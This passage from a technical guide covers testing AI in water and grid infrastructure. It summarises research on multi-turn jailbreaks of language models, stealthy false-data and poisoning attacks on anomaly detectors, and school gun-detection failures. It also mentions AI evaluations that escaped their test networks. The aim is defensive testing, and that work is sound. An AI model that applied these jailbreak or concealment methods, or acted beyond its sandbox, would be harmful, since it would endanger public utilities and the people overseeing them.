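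These rules are reasonable, but experts have not agreed on them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST, 2026) collects the views of people who build, use and evaluate AI. Workshop participants were still asking how often to re-evaluate a system, and whether "continuous" really means continuous. Frequent small changes could produce more triggers than the staff can handle. The inventory shows which cases a small change could affect, so staff can run only those, and a scheduled run of the full suite can catch whatever that selection leaves out.

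### How monitoring and red teaming work together

CISA's predictive-maintenance example combines monitoring with red teaming. An AI system reads data from the plant but cannot change anything there, and it recommends when to take equipment out of service. Dashboards show its performance, logs record its inputs and outputs with timestamps, and a statistical check flags unusual predictions. Red teams also regularly attack the system.

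Suppose the system usually predicts 12 hours of downtime a month for a generator, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean (here, below 6 or above 18 hours), so a jump to 25 hours would raise an alarm. Testers can then load the logged inputs into a copy of the system and return them to normal values one at a time until they find the reading that caused the jump.

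The red team would look for attacks that the check cannot detect. It might alter copied vibration readings so that a worn bearing looks healthy. The prediction would then stay at 12 hours instead of rising to 30, and the dashboard would show an ordinary month. The engineers could then add a rule that compares vibration with bearing temperature, so an attacker would have to falsify both. They could also search the old logs for months when the two disagreed, in case somebody had already used the attack.

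Operators can monitor much more than a model's predictions. Rao and colleagues sort the field into six categories, and the examples below show what each could mean at the utility.

| Category | Question | Possible measure at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of the detector's alarms that engineers confirm |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Delay between a sensor reading and the alarm |
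| Human factors | Is the output clear and useful to people? | Share of camera alerts that guards dismiss unopened |
| Security | Is the system open to attack or misuse? | Suspicious text in contractors' reports |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and policies? | Age of the oldest stored camera images |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people more widely? | Customers who lose supply because of a false alarm |

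Rao and colleagues count any measurement after deployment as monitoring, including repeated tests. Their security category therefore includes some testing in the narrower sense of planting test cases.

Many of the obstacles they found would affect the utility directly. Correct answers for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is getting worse. Planted cases avoid this problem because the tester knows the answer in advance. Participants also struggled to set baselines and to decide how large a deviation should prompt action. They had difficulty with logs too, because the parts of a system often keep them in different places. At the utility, investigating one missed intruder could require matching records from a camera, a server and a vendor's cloud service.

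Some obstacles would weaken the programme from the start. Staff may use AI services through personal accounts, which would never appear in the inventory. Organisations have little incentive to report incidents, so the utility might not hear about an attack that had already worked elsewhere. Participants complained about the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff, and one described waiting months for approval to run a field study.

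The NIST report shows what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, and took the participants' comments from notes. They report more than 250 participants, although the attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They focused on generative AI. They list Homeland Security among the federal bodies attending, but not the Departments of Energy and Transportation or the Environmental Protection Agency. The obstacles may well be worse in operational technology, where equipment is older and testers have less freedom to experiment.

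### Where the tests run

Test environments range from an inexpensive imitation of the plant to the plant itself. Tests in more realistic environments show more about how a system will behave, but they are slower and riskier.

A simulation is software that imitates a process. The utility could plant thousands of valve faults in a simulated tank overnight, at no risk to the water supply. CISA notes that low-fidelity tests of this kind allow quick repetition early on. But a simulation includes only what its programmers thought to put in. If the simulated valves always open fully, the tests won't show how the detector responds to one that sticks halfway.

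A digital twin is a simulation of one plant that engineers keep up to date with that plant's data. A twin of the utility's works would have the right tank sizes and the current dosing routine. It can still differ from the real plant, and it can become outdated just as a detector can. An error that the twin shares with the detector is harder to notice. If a fouled flow meter supplies data to both, they may agree and both be wrong. Engineers should occasionally compare the twin with a measurement it does not use, such as a manual reading.

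Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real controllers to a simulated process. It can reveal problems that software imitations hide, such as a controller that responds too slowly or formats a message unexpectedly. Where physical effects don't matter, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* suggests virtual controllers as a faster alternative. Either way, the test bench contains only some of the plant's equipment. A new controller on a bench may behave differently from one that has spent 15 years in a damp pump house, and without an operator present, the test can't show whether one would misread an alarm.

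Shadow mode is useful well after the first deployment. Each time the utility retrains its detector, it can run the new version beside the old one and examine every case where they disagree. Shadow mode is a good way to measure false alarms under real conditions, but it is less informative about missed attacks because few or no attacks will occur during the trial. Testers can fill this gap by planting faults in a copy of the live data, though they still won't learn how operators would react to the alarms or how the plant would respond to the operators' actions.

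Only a test in production can show that an alarm from the real sensor reaches the right person in time, but it can still miss a lot. Nobody can safely overflow a real tank, so the most dangerous cases have to be tested in the less realistic environments. Testers usually run production tests when demand is low, so they don't see how the system performs under full load. Operators who know about the test may also watch their screens more closely than usual.

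A sensible rule is to run each case in the cheapest environment that can test it adequately. The utility might try 5,000 valve faults in simulation, repeat the 50 most troublesome on real controllers and reproduce two of those in the plant. If results differ between two environments, the engineers should find out why before trusting either.

Moving data between environments also creates risk. Recorded plant data makes tests more realistic, but CISA warns against exposing production data in non-production systems. Network diagrams and control logic are especially useful to attackers and stay useful for years. A test laboratory that holds them needs protection similar to the plant's.

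### Keeping a test from stopping the plant

An intrusive test can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. If testers plant a false reading that a tank is full, it may reach the pump controller as well as the detector, and the controller will stop the pump. A flood of test messages can delay real ones on a slow industrial network. Some older controllers stop responding when they receive traffic they were not built to handle. Even a test that does not reach any equipment can set off alarms that distract operators from a real fault.

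The first safeguard is the rules of engagement, a written agreement on which systems testers may touch, which techniques they may use, what hours the test runs and who can end it. At the utility, a red team might be allowed to send false readings to the detector's input but not to the network that carries commands to the pumps. The rules also specify who is told about the test in advance. The result is more realistic if the guard does not know, but at least one supervisor on duty must know, or someone may call the police to a staged break-in.

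Live tests belong in maintenance windows, when the plant can tolerate an interruption. For a water utility, this could be a night when the tanks have enough water in reserve and engineers are on site. The utility can repeat a few harmless tests at busier times to check that the results still hold.

Stop conditions state when a test must end, and engineers should work them out beforehand. Suppose a tank has an area of 200 m² and fills 100 m³ an hour faster than it empties. If operators need 20 minutes to switch to manual control, the level will rise in that time by

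ΔL = (inflow − outflow) · Δt / A = 100 × (1/3) / 200 ≈ 0.17 m

The test must therefore stop when the water is still at least 0.17 m below the overflow. Doubling this distance to 0.34 m would allow for a slow reaction. The testers should also end the test if they cannot explain an alarm, since it might come from a real fault.

Test data needs a mark that people and logging software can recognise. Without one, planted readings could end up in the plant's archive and poison the detector when it is next retrained. However, the detector must not receive the mark, or it could learn to respond to the mark instead of the fault. Engineers can keep the mark in a separate log that lists the time and sensor of each planted reading.

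The fallback must be ready before the test begins. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident plans. Staff can practise this first by taking the detector offline and running the plant on conventional alarms for an hour. If they struggle, the utility should fix the problem before it lets anyone attack the detector.

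Testers also need to isolate their tests from other people's systems. Disclosures in 2026 revealed that misconfigured AI evaluations had reached real organisations. Telling an AI attacker to stay inside the test network is not enough if the network has a way out. Before each run, testers should try to reach an outside address and a production device from inside the test environment, and begin only if both attempts fail.

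### Automated tools and the judgement of results

Automated tools can do much of the repetitive work of running a test suite. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes an open-source tool that loads the test cases, sends them to the target system, evaluates the responses and writes a report. The paper demonstrates the tool on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a language model's safety training.

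The attack they automated takes place over several messages. The attacker might pose as a teacher who wants to stop students from making fake passports, and gradually get the model to explain how to make one. The researchers ran 25 such scenarios against nine language models, for a total of 225 attacks. In one round, the tool sent the same prepared messages whatever the target replied. In another, a second language model could rewrite the messages to suit the target's answers. The researchers checked the conversations themselves and found that 19 attacks had succeeded with the fixed messages and 108 with the adapted ones.

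This matters for regression tests, which often use fixed inputs. A suite containing only the prepared messages would have made the models look far safer than they were. The utility should keep its fixed cases because they allow a fair comparison between rounds, but passing those alone is weak evidence that the system can resist an attacker who adapts to its behaviour.

A language model also judged whether each attack had succeeded. Its verdicts matched the researchers' in 92% of the adapted conversations and 79% of the fixed ones. The 79% figure obscures a high rate of false positives. In the fixed conversations, the judge labelled 60 attacks successful, but only 16 were, and it missed 3 others. The researchers rejected all five of the successes it reported against one model, Nemotron 3 Super. They had designed the judge for adapted conversations, and it performed poorly when the fixed ones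 went off topic.

A utility that relied on this judge could waste days on false findings. People should review every reported success, and a sample of the passes to look for missed attacks. They should repeat this whenever the test method changes, because a judge that is accurate on one kind of test may be less accurate on another. Human reviewers can also make mistakes. Lempinen and colleagues found some answers hard to classify, such as advice on spotting a crime that would also help someone commit it.

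The study covered one type of attack on nine openly available models, and the harms included counterfeiting and insurance fraud, which have little to do with waterworks. AVISE's published tests are for language models only, so the utility could not use them on its detector. Of the other tools that Lempinen and colleagues reviewed, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is the most relevant to sensors and cameras because it handles tables of data, images and video, but it takes considerable expertise to set up. They criticise garak, a scanner for language models, for its fixed sets of attacks and high margin of error, and PyRIT for needing extensive work on prompts and lacking formal reports. They were promoting their own tool, but much of this criticism comes from earlier reviews by other researchers.

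Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming generally concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects the system around it. Better tools would not solve this problem. A tool connected to the maintenance assistant's language model might send it prompts about fake passports all night without revealing that the assistant can close a work order without anyone's approval. They recommend teams that mix technical staff with people who know the setting. At the utility, the team would include an operator and a guard. It would also examine how updates reach the system, whether engineers can return to an earlier version and what happens when an outside service fails.

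Majumdar and colleagues present an argument rather than measurements, so the size of the gap is unclear. They also accept that much of what is called red teaming could be structured and automated. Automating the routine cases would give human testers more time to question the design.

### What to record

A test result of "failed" is of little use to an engineer who cannot reproduce the failure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want each report to describe the vulnerable interface, the attacker's capabilities, the behaviour the attack produced and how often it succeeded. They also want it to name the objective the attack violated, the effect on operations and a recommended remedy. For a language-model agent, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds a full trace of the agent's actions, including every tool call and memory read. The trace can reveal that the agent opened a file it had no reason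 to open, even if its final answer looks harmless.

A useful entry for the detector might record that version 14, with its threshold at 15, missed a falsified valve signal in 6 of 20 attempts on the hardware bench. It would include the time of each attempt, the readings the testers changed and the largest reconstruction error. It would also record that an attacker needs access to one sensor cabinet, and that water could leave the tank for an hour before a conventional alarm sounded. Another engineer could repeat the test from this entry, and the utility could add the test to its regression suite the same day.

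Testers should also record unclear results. If the alarm sounded after 11 minutes in one attempt instead of the permitted ten, they should note the delay and not count the attempt as a pass. Several such entries may show a slow decline before the first outright failure.

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes performative if nobody tracks and prioritises the findings, fixes the faults and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones. Each entry therefore needs an owner and a date for the next decision. The record also needs strict access controls, because it lists attacks that will work until engineers fix the faults.

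## Testing models that read sensor data for operational awareness

The invented utility's autoencoder reconstructs the sensor readings, while some other anomaly detectors predict the next readings from earlier ones. In both cases, the residuals are the differences between the real readings and the model's values. The detector combines the residuals into a score and compares it with the alarm threshold.

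The scoring rule and the threshold strongly affect what the detector misses. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a published design whose threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the error on normal training data, so about one normal moment in 200 exceeds it. To avoid an alarm each time, the design averages the error over a window, which was 60 seconds long for one of the water systems studied. A longer window gives fewer false alarms but delays real ones, and it can hide a brief attack completely.

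### Why false readings that agree with one another can pass

Power engineers were using residuals to find bad meter readings by the 1970s. They estimate the state of a grid from more readings than they strictly need, so that the readings can be checked against each other. The textbook model is

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state of the system and e is the meters' random error. The matrix H gives the reading that each meter should show for any state. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, calculates the residuals r = z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if their overall size ‖r‖ exceeds a threshold.

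Suppose two equally accurate sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 100. H is then a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the two readings. The alarm threshold is 1.

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | ‖r‖ | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors honest | 100.2 and 99.8 | 100 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.28 | No |
| One shifted by 5 | 105.2 and 99.8 | 102.5 | 2.7 and −2.7 | 3.82 | Yes |
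| Both shifted by 5 | 105.2 and 104.8 | 105 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.28 | No |

When both readings shift by 5, the estimate also shifts by 5 and the residuals stay the same, so a lower threshold would not detect the change.

The same is true of larger systems. If someone adds Hc to the readings, where c is any error in the state, the best estimate becomes x̂ + c and the residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

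*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) shows that in a grid with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who can alter more than m − n meters can always find false readings that pass. In the two-sensor example m − n is 1, so the attacker must alter both sensors. An attack on a grid may require far fewer meters, because each meter's reading depends on only a small part of the network. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes, altering 10 of the 1,122 meters was usually enough to insert a chosen error into one quantity. The simulations used a linear approximation of power flow that becomes less accurate in large grids, so they are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how many meters a real attack would need.

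The utility's autoencoder has no matrix H, but it has learned similar relations from recordings. It will reproduce false readings accurately if they resemble normal operation, whatever the plant is doing. This can happen without an attacker. If a technician calibrates two level sensors against the same faulty gauge, both will be wrong by the same amount and still agree. Testers should therefore find out which sensors share wiring, software or a calibration routine, and shift their readings together.

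### What testers vary and what they record

Testers can make a false-data test harder by altering readings from more sensors, by making smaller or slower changes, or by assuming that the attacker knows more.

Which sensors a test corrupts matters as much as how many. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) describes a test that adds noise and a constant bias to at most 6% of a grid's measurements, picked at random. This imitates faulty sensors reasonably well, but an attacker would pick measurements that support one another. A more realistic test of an attack on the utility would corrupt all the sensors connected to one controller.

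*Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) includes a class of tests that shift reported load between grid locations without changing the total, so checking the total doesn't reveal them. It defines the size of a test as the largest shift at any location, as a percentage of the true load there. If testers shift 20 MW of reported load from a district that uses 100 MW to one that uses 80 MW, the shifts are 20% and 25%, so the size of the test is 25%.

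A detector that catches sudden changes can miss slow ones. Suppose a rule compares a tank's level with its flows every 10 seconds and allows a mismatch of up to 2 mm. It catches a false jump of 50 mm immediately. If the reading instead drifts from the true level by 1 mm every 10 seconds, it never breaks the rule, but after an hour it is wrong by 360 mm. A second rule that adds up the mismatches over the hour would catch the drift.

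Testers should report results separately for attackers with different knowledge. One might know nothing about the detector, another might have a few days of recorded readings, and a third might know the model and its threshold.

Comparing detectors by detection rate alone can lead testers to choose the wrong one. Suppose detector A catches 18 of 20 planted attacks, each after 40 minutes, and detector B catches 15, each after 2 minutes. In every attack, a tank with a base of 200 m² fills 100 m³ an hour faster than it empties, so the level rises 50 cm an hour. It rises 33 cm before A's alarm and less than 2 cm before B's. If the tank overflows after a rise of 30 cm, all of A's alarms come too late. Testers therefore need to record the time to detection and the attack's physical effect by then, as well as the share of attacks detected.

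Testers also need to record false alarms, since a detector that always sounds an alarm would catch every attack. Small false alarm percentages can be misleading. A detector that checks the plant once a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal moments is in alarm for about 14 minutes a day.

### Experiments on water systems

Researchers often test industrial detectors on the same few public datasets. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes three of them, none of which comes from a plant that serves the public. The SWaT water treatment testbed supplied 7 days of normal readings and 4 days with attacks. WADI, a water distribution testbed connected to SWaT, supplied 14 days of normal readings and 2 days with attacks. HAI combines laboratory hardware with simulated power generation and contains 50 attack scenarios.

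Erba and colleagues used WADI recordings and data from a simulated water network with 43 sensors. On WADI, the detector originally flagged 68% of the moments when an attack was under way. An attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked reduced this to 12% by falsifying readings from 4 of the 82 sensors. A second attacker knew only the general type of detector and had trained a neural network to make abnormal readings look normal. With control of every sensor, this attacker reduced detection to 31% on WADI and from 60% to 14% on the simulated network.

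Replaying old readings was a less reliable way to hide an attack. It worked well when the attacker replaced every sensor's readings. But on the simulated network, replacing only some of them usually caused more alarms than no concealment at all, because the old readings did not fit the current ones. The attacker had to replace the readings of about 40 of the 43 sensors before replay reduced alarms. A tester who tried only partial replays would have greatly overestimated the detector.

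These percentages are calculated over moments, so they do not show how many attacks would have gone completely unnoticed. Erba and colleagues also ran a small live trial on the WADI testbed, in which they physically disturbed the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the disturbances, but it caught none when they also falsified the readings sent to it. The trial made the strong assumption that the attacker could falsify every sensor's readings.

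The live trial also showed why testers should measure false alarms again after installation. During seven hours without an attack, the detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, so it was wrongly in alarm almost 5% of the time, compared with 1% on the recordings. Seven hours is too short to give a precise rate, and the live detector used different settings, but a utility that had planned for 1% could have been badly unprepared.

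Results from one plant may not carry over to another. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that the same method had an F1 score of 0.832 on SWaT recordings and 0.615 on WADI. F1 combines the share of attack moments that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The paper partly attributes the gap to three of WADI's 15 attacks, which changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. A detector that learns without labelled attacks has little chance of catching these. Testers should work out whether such a small change could cause harm, for example by building up over several days, before they count the miss as a vulnerability.

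### Experiments on grid forecasts

A load forecaster does not raise alarms itself, and a wrong forecast causes harm only through the decisions that people or software base on it. Tests should therefore check how forecast errors affect those decisions.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, tested how altered weather data affects recovery from a blackout. Operators reconnect areas in stages and use load forecasts to estimate how much power each stage will draw. The researchers altered a small number of weather inputs to a forecasting model, made a restoration plan from the resulting forecast, and checked the plan against the true loads in a simulated 123-node network. Some stages became infeasible because the local generators could not match the load or change their output fast enough.

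*Mind the Intention* (2026) examines a solar forecasting model whose training data an attacker has poisoned so that a particular input pattern triggers a false forecast. In a simulated 33-node network, the model predicted too much solar power. The voltage-control settings stayed the same, so a tester who checked only voltage control would have reported no effect. But the batteries stored too little energy, electric vehicles lost charging time, and the network had to buy power at peak prices.

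Testers can also record how large a change must be before a person would notice it. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) covers the price forecasts that factories use to decide when to use electricity. The researchers altered the forecasting model's inputs by increasing amounts and judged from plots that a user could fairly easily spot changes above 0.1 on their scale. This threshold is the researchers' own judgement, and a utility could get a better one by showing its operators a mix of altered and unaltered data and counting how many they identify correctly.

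### How repeated tests separate drift from manipulation

High residuals can mean that the plant has changed, that a sensor is faulty or that someone is falsifying data. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, the plant produces unfamiliar readings but their meaning stays the same, as when a heatwave raises demand. In real drift, the meaning changes, so a night-time flow that used to indicate a leak may be normal after a new housing estate opens. Real drift makes the expected results of some old test cases wrong, and engineers have to revise those results before rerunning the tests.

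When normal sensor readings drift, a threshold set on older data can flag most of them as anomalies. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed recorded outputs from five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. The study scored all the residuals in the same way and set each threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. On SWaT's later normal readings, four detectors flagged about 80%. The fifth, which derives its process model automatically from normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

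The utility can investigate such a rise by keeping its old models and recordings and testing every combination of old and new. In this invented example, engineers plant the same 20 faults each time:

| | January recordings | July recordings |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 18 detected, 1% false alarms | 17 detected, 12% false alarms |
| Model retrained in July | 13 detected, 4% false alarms | 12 detected, 1% false alarms |

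The January model still gets its original result on the January recordings, so the test equipment is probably sound. Its false alarms on the July recordings show that the normal readings have changed. Retraining brings the false alarms back to 1%, but the new model misses five more faults, which a dashboard of false alarms would not show. If most of those faults involve the same sensor, the engineers should suspect its recent data and check it with a manual measurement. If the measurement matches the sensor, the plant has changed. If it does not, the sensor is faulty or someone is falsifying its readings.

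A model that fits normal data better can also detect attacks worse, even if no one has manipulated it. Shi and colleagues adapted one detector to HAI and reduced its error on normal data by 27.3%. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks attack moments above normal ones, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they recalculated its typical residuals for the adapted model, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the original ones. An engineer who checked only the prediction error would not have known whether detection had improved or worsened.

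Automatic drift detectors cannot replace planted cases. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that commonly used detection methods can miss drift that follows certain patterns. Detectors can also flag an attack as drift. Shi and colleagues found outdated references by checking for persistently high residuals, which a long attack also produces.

### How retraining can teach a detector to accept an attack

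Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for drift, but it gives anyone who can alter that data a way to influence the model. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, simulated an attacker who controls one sensor and gradually shifts its readings over several rounds of retraining. Each change is too small to raise an alarm, so the detector learns from it. Eventually, the detector accepts a false reading it would originally have flagged, such as a low level in a tank that is nearly full.

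They tested this on an autoencoder with seven attacks reconstructed on SWaT recordings. The simpler of their two methods worked for all seven attacks when the autoencoder examined two time steps at once, and for six when it examined ten or more. A stricter threshold also made the attacks harder, and they could cut the threshold to a quarter of its default value without causing false alarms on SWaT. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that such a strict threshold might soon cause false alarms at a plant whose normal behaviour drifts. Some test conditions favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the detector. Each model also covered only three or four sensors and actuators, which left few other signals to contradict the false one.

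Attack data can also enter a training set by accident, for example when someone mislabels the start of an attack. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 detectors by mixing recorded SWaT attacks into the normal training data. A neural network had the best F1 score on clean data, 0.88, but fell to 0.44 when the added data amounted to 1% of the original, or about seven hours in a month of recordings. Principal component analysis, a much simpler linear method, started at 0.81 and lost at most 0.045, even at 10%.

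A utility that cannot be sure its recordings are clean might reasonably choose the simpler method. But the study used only one dataset, and it took the added readings from the same recorded attacks as the test readings, which may have exaggerated the damage. On the other hand, Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold using clean data with labelled attacks, which few utilities would have.

Excluding readings that set off alarms is sensible but does not stop a slow attack. Shi and colleagues tried a related safeguard, updating each detector's reference for normal residuals every hour from a 12-hour window and pausing the updates when alarms were frequent. Some detectors still came to treat one SWaT attack as normal, because it lasted ten hours and could fill most of the window.

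The researchers measured the effect of updating with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack moment a higher score than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 15 pairs of detector and dataset, the average AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 when they updated every pair, and 0.809 when they updated only the pairs with persistently high residuals. All eight of the other pairs got worse when updated. This is good evidence against retraining on a fixed schedule without checking whether the model needs it. The evidence for the selective rule is weaker, because they chose which pairs to update using the whole recording, which a live plant could not do. In a trial on short batch processes, updating improved detection on only 5 of the 17 recordings that met the rule's criterion.

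The utility can protect itself by comparing each retrained model with both the previous version and the one it originally approved. If it checked only against the previous version and accepted any drop in the detection rate of up to 2 percentage points, a loss of 1 point a month would pass every time, but the detector would be 12 points worse after a year. The engineers should also keep the original training data and the planted cases where nobody who can write to the plant's archive can change them. They can test the retraining process by adding known attack data to a copy of the archive and checking whether anyone notices before the new model enters service.

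### Do the tests assume unrealistic access?

Many published attacks assume access that few intruders would have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes often and is normally available only in well-protected control centres. The attacker also has to alter meters, many of which are in secured substations, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong. Someone with that much control could perhaps damage the plant directly, without deceiving a detector.

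Deception is still useful to such an attacker because it gives the damage time to develop. Erba and colleagues recount that the Stuxnet malware slowed nuclear centrifuges while falsifying the sensor readings to avoid detection. The operation was exceptional, but it shows that attackers have combined physical damage with false readings outside a laboratory.

Later experiments also assume the attacker knows less. In one of Erba and colleagues' tests, an attacker who controlled every sensor but did not know how the detector worked internally needed only 16 hours of normal WADI data to reduce detection from 68% to 24%. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes tests on a simulated grid with real demand data, where the attacker has no access to the network's layout, the actual local demand or the detector's decisions. These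 tests answer the objection about knowledge but not the one about control, because the attacker still has to alter some readings.

Some of that data is easier to reach than a substation meter. Chao and colleagues chose weather inputs because forecasters often receive them from outside companies over external networks. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts, though the attack did not necessarily alter any forecasts. Kravchik and colleagues argue that sensors spread over a large area are easier to tamper with than a guarded control room. Some plants may also have a single point from which an intruder could alter many readings, like the gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory.

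The objection is a good reason not to treat published success rates as estimates of how often real attacks would succeed. It is a weaker reason to skip the tests, because a shared calibration error can make sensors agree on the same wrong reading without an intruder. The test record should include the access each successful attack required, which can also help the utility choose a remedy. If attacks succeed only when the tester controls every sensor, protecting the network better may help more than improving the detector. If they succeed from one unlocked cabinet at a remote pumping station, the utility should lock the cabinet and add a measurement that nobody can alter from there.

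## Testing AI used for physical security

The software at the invented utility's fence analyzes camera images, which vary with the light, the weather and people's clothes. When it raises an alert, a guard still has to see it, judge it correctly and get someone to the fence in time. Testing only the software would therefore leave out much of what determines whether an intruder gets in.

Most of the public evidence about AI security systems comes from schools and public transport, not utilities, but some of the products are the same. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), hospitals and transit systems, as well as schools, have installed software that checks images from existing cameras for guns. The transit agency for the Las Vegas area uses the software in all its transit centres.

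### From the scene to the response

The table follows a detection from the fence to the response.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Someone approaches | Fog, darkness, a hedge, or a weapon under a coat | Vary the route, hour, weather and clothing |
| Camera or scanner | A sensor records the person | It points elsewhere, has a dirty lens or is too far away | Walk through the whole area it should cover |
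| Model | Software scores what it finds | A crouching person gets a low score | Save the score from each staged approach |
| Threshold | A high enough score triggers an alert | Too high a setting misses people, too low a setting floods the guard | Replay recordings at several settings and count both errors |
| Guard | A person judges the image | The guard misreads it, dismisses it unopened or is away from the screen | Stage approaches that the guard does not expect |
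| Response | Someone goes to the fence or calls the police | Help comes too late, goes to the wrong place or acts on a cancelled alert | Time the response, and cancel some alerts to see who stands down |

A failure at any step can let the intruder through. Suppose the cameras get a usable view of 90% of staged intruders, the software raises an alert for 95% of those, the guard acts on 90% of the alerts, and help arrives in time in 80% of the remaining cases. The share of intruders stopped is

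0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62

The vendor could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate, but the utility would stop only 62% of intruders. Software that detected 99% would raise that share to 64%. Moving the cameras instead, so that they get a usable view of 98% of intruders, would raise it to 67%.

Testers should measure all four figures in the same staged approaches, because fog that lowers the software's score also makes the image harder for a guard to judge. If they tested the software in fog and the guard on clear images, the product of the four figures would probably be too high.

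### A gun outside the camera's view

On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old in the cafeteria and then killed himself. The school used AI gun-detection software from Omnilert. A school district spokesperson told reporters the next day that the software had failed to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

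The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert told WPLN News that its software had not malfunctioned. It said the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which pointed at a different part of the room. That camera later detected police officers' guns, which Omnilert cites as proof that the system was fully functional. The detection is good evidence that the model and the alerts worked, but it also shows that a working model helps little when the cameras running it cover only part of a room.

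A student injured by the gunman sued Omnilert in May 2026. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports his claim that the company did not adequately disclose limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has established this.

A walk-through can reveal gaps in coverage. Testers could divide a cafeteria of 20 by 16 metres into 80 squares, each two metres wide, and have someone hold up a replica gun in every square. If 30 squares produced no alert, the system would have missed a gun in more than a third of the room. The utility could do the same along its fence, and repeat the walk whenever a hedge grows or someone moves a camera. Omnilert told Undark that it now recommends that schools enable the software on all eligible cameras where feasible.

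Even full coverage might not have prevented the shooting. The gunman fired ten shots within 17 seconds. Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, quotes Omnilert's chief executive as saying that the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon. If the pistol stayed hidden until the first shot, as Omnilert believes, perfect detection could have helped the police find the gunman but could hardly have stopped him. Testers should therefore count detections and also compare the response time with the time an attacker needs.

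### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

Nine months later, Omnilert's software raised a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after mistaking a bag of Doritos for a gun. Police officers pointed guns at a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, then handcuffed him, searched him and found the chips, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

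The system sent its alert at 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

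According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video, enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. Investigators warned that zooming in on a phone could cause users to overlook a cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The school system said it had trained its administrators in person but had no attendance logs to prove it.

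Omnilert told CBS News that the system "operated as designed" (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*). When four students sued in November 2026, the company apologised for what they had gone through. It told WMAR-2 News that missing a real gun was the worst possible outcome and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). The school system accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts.

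If Omnilert is right that its software worked as intended, a test of the software alone would have passed, and police would still have drawn their guns on a teenager. Testers could check the last step without a camera or replica by sending a marked practice alert, canceling it after two minutes, and asking each of the 15 recipients five minutes later whether it was still active. They would have to warn the police first. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported the inspector general's concern that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

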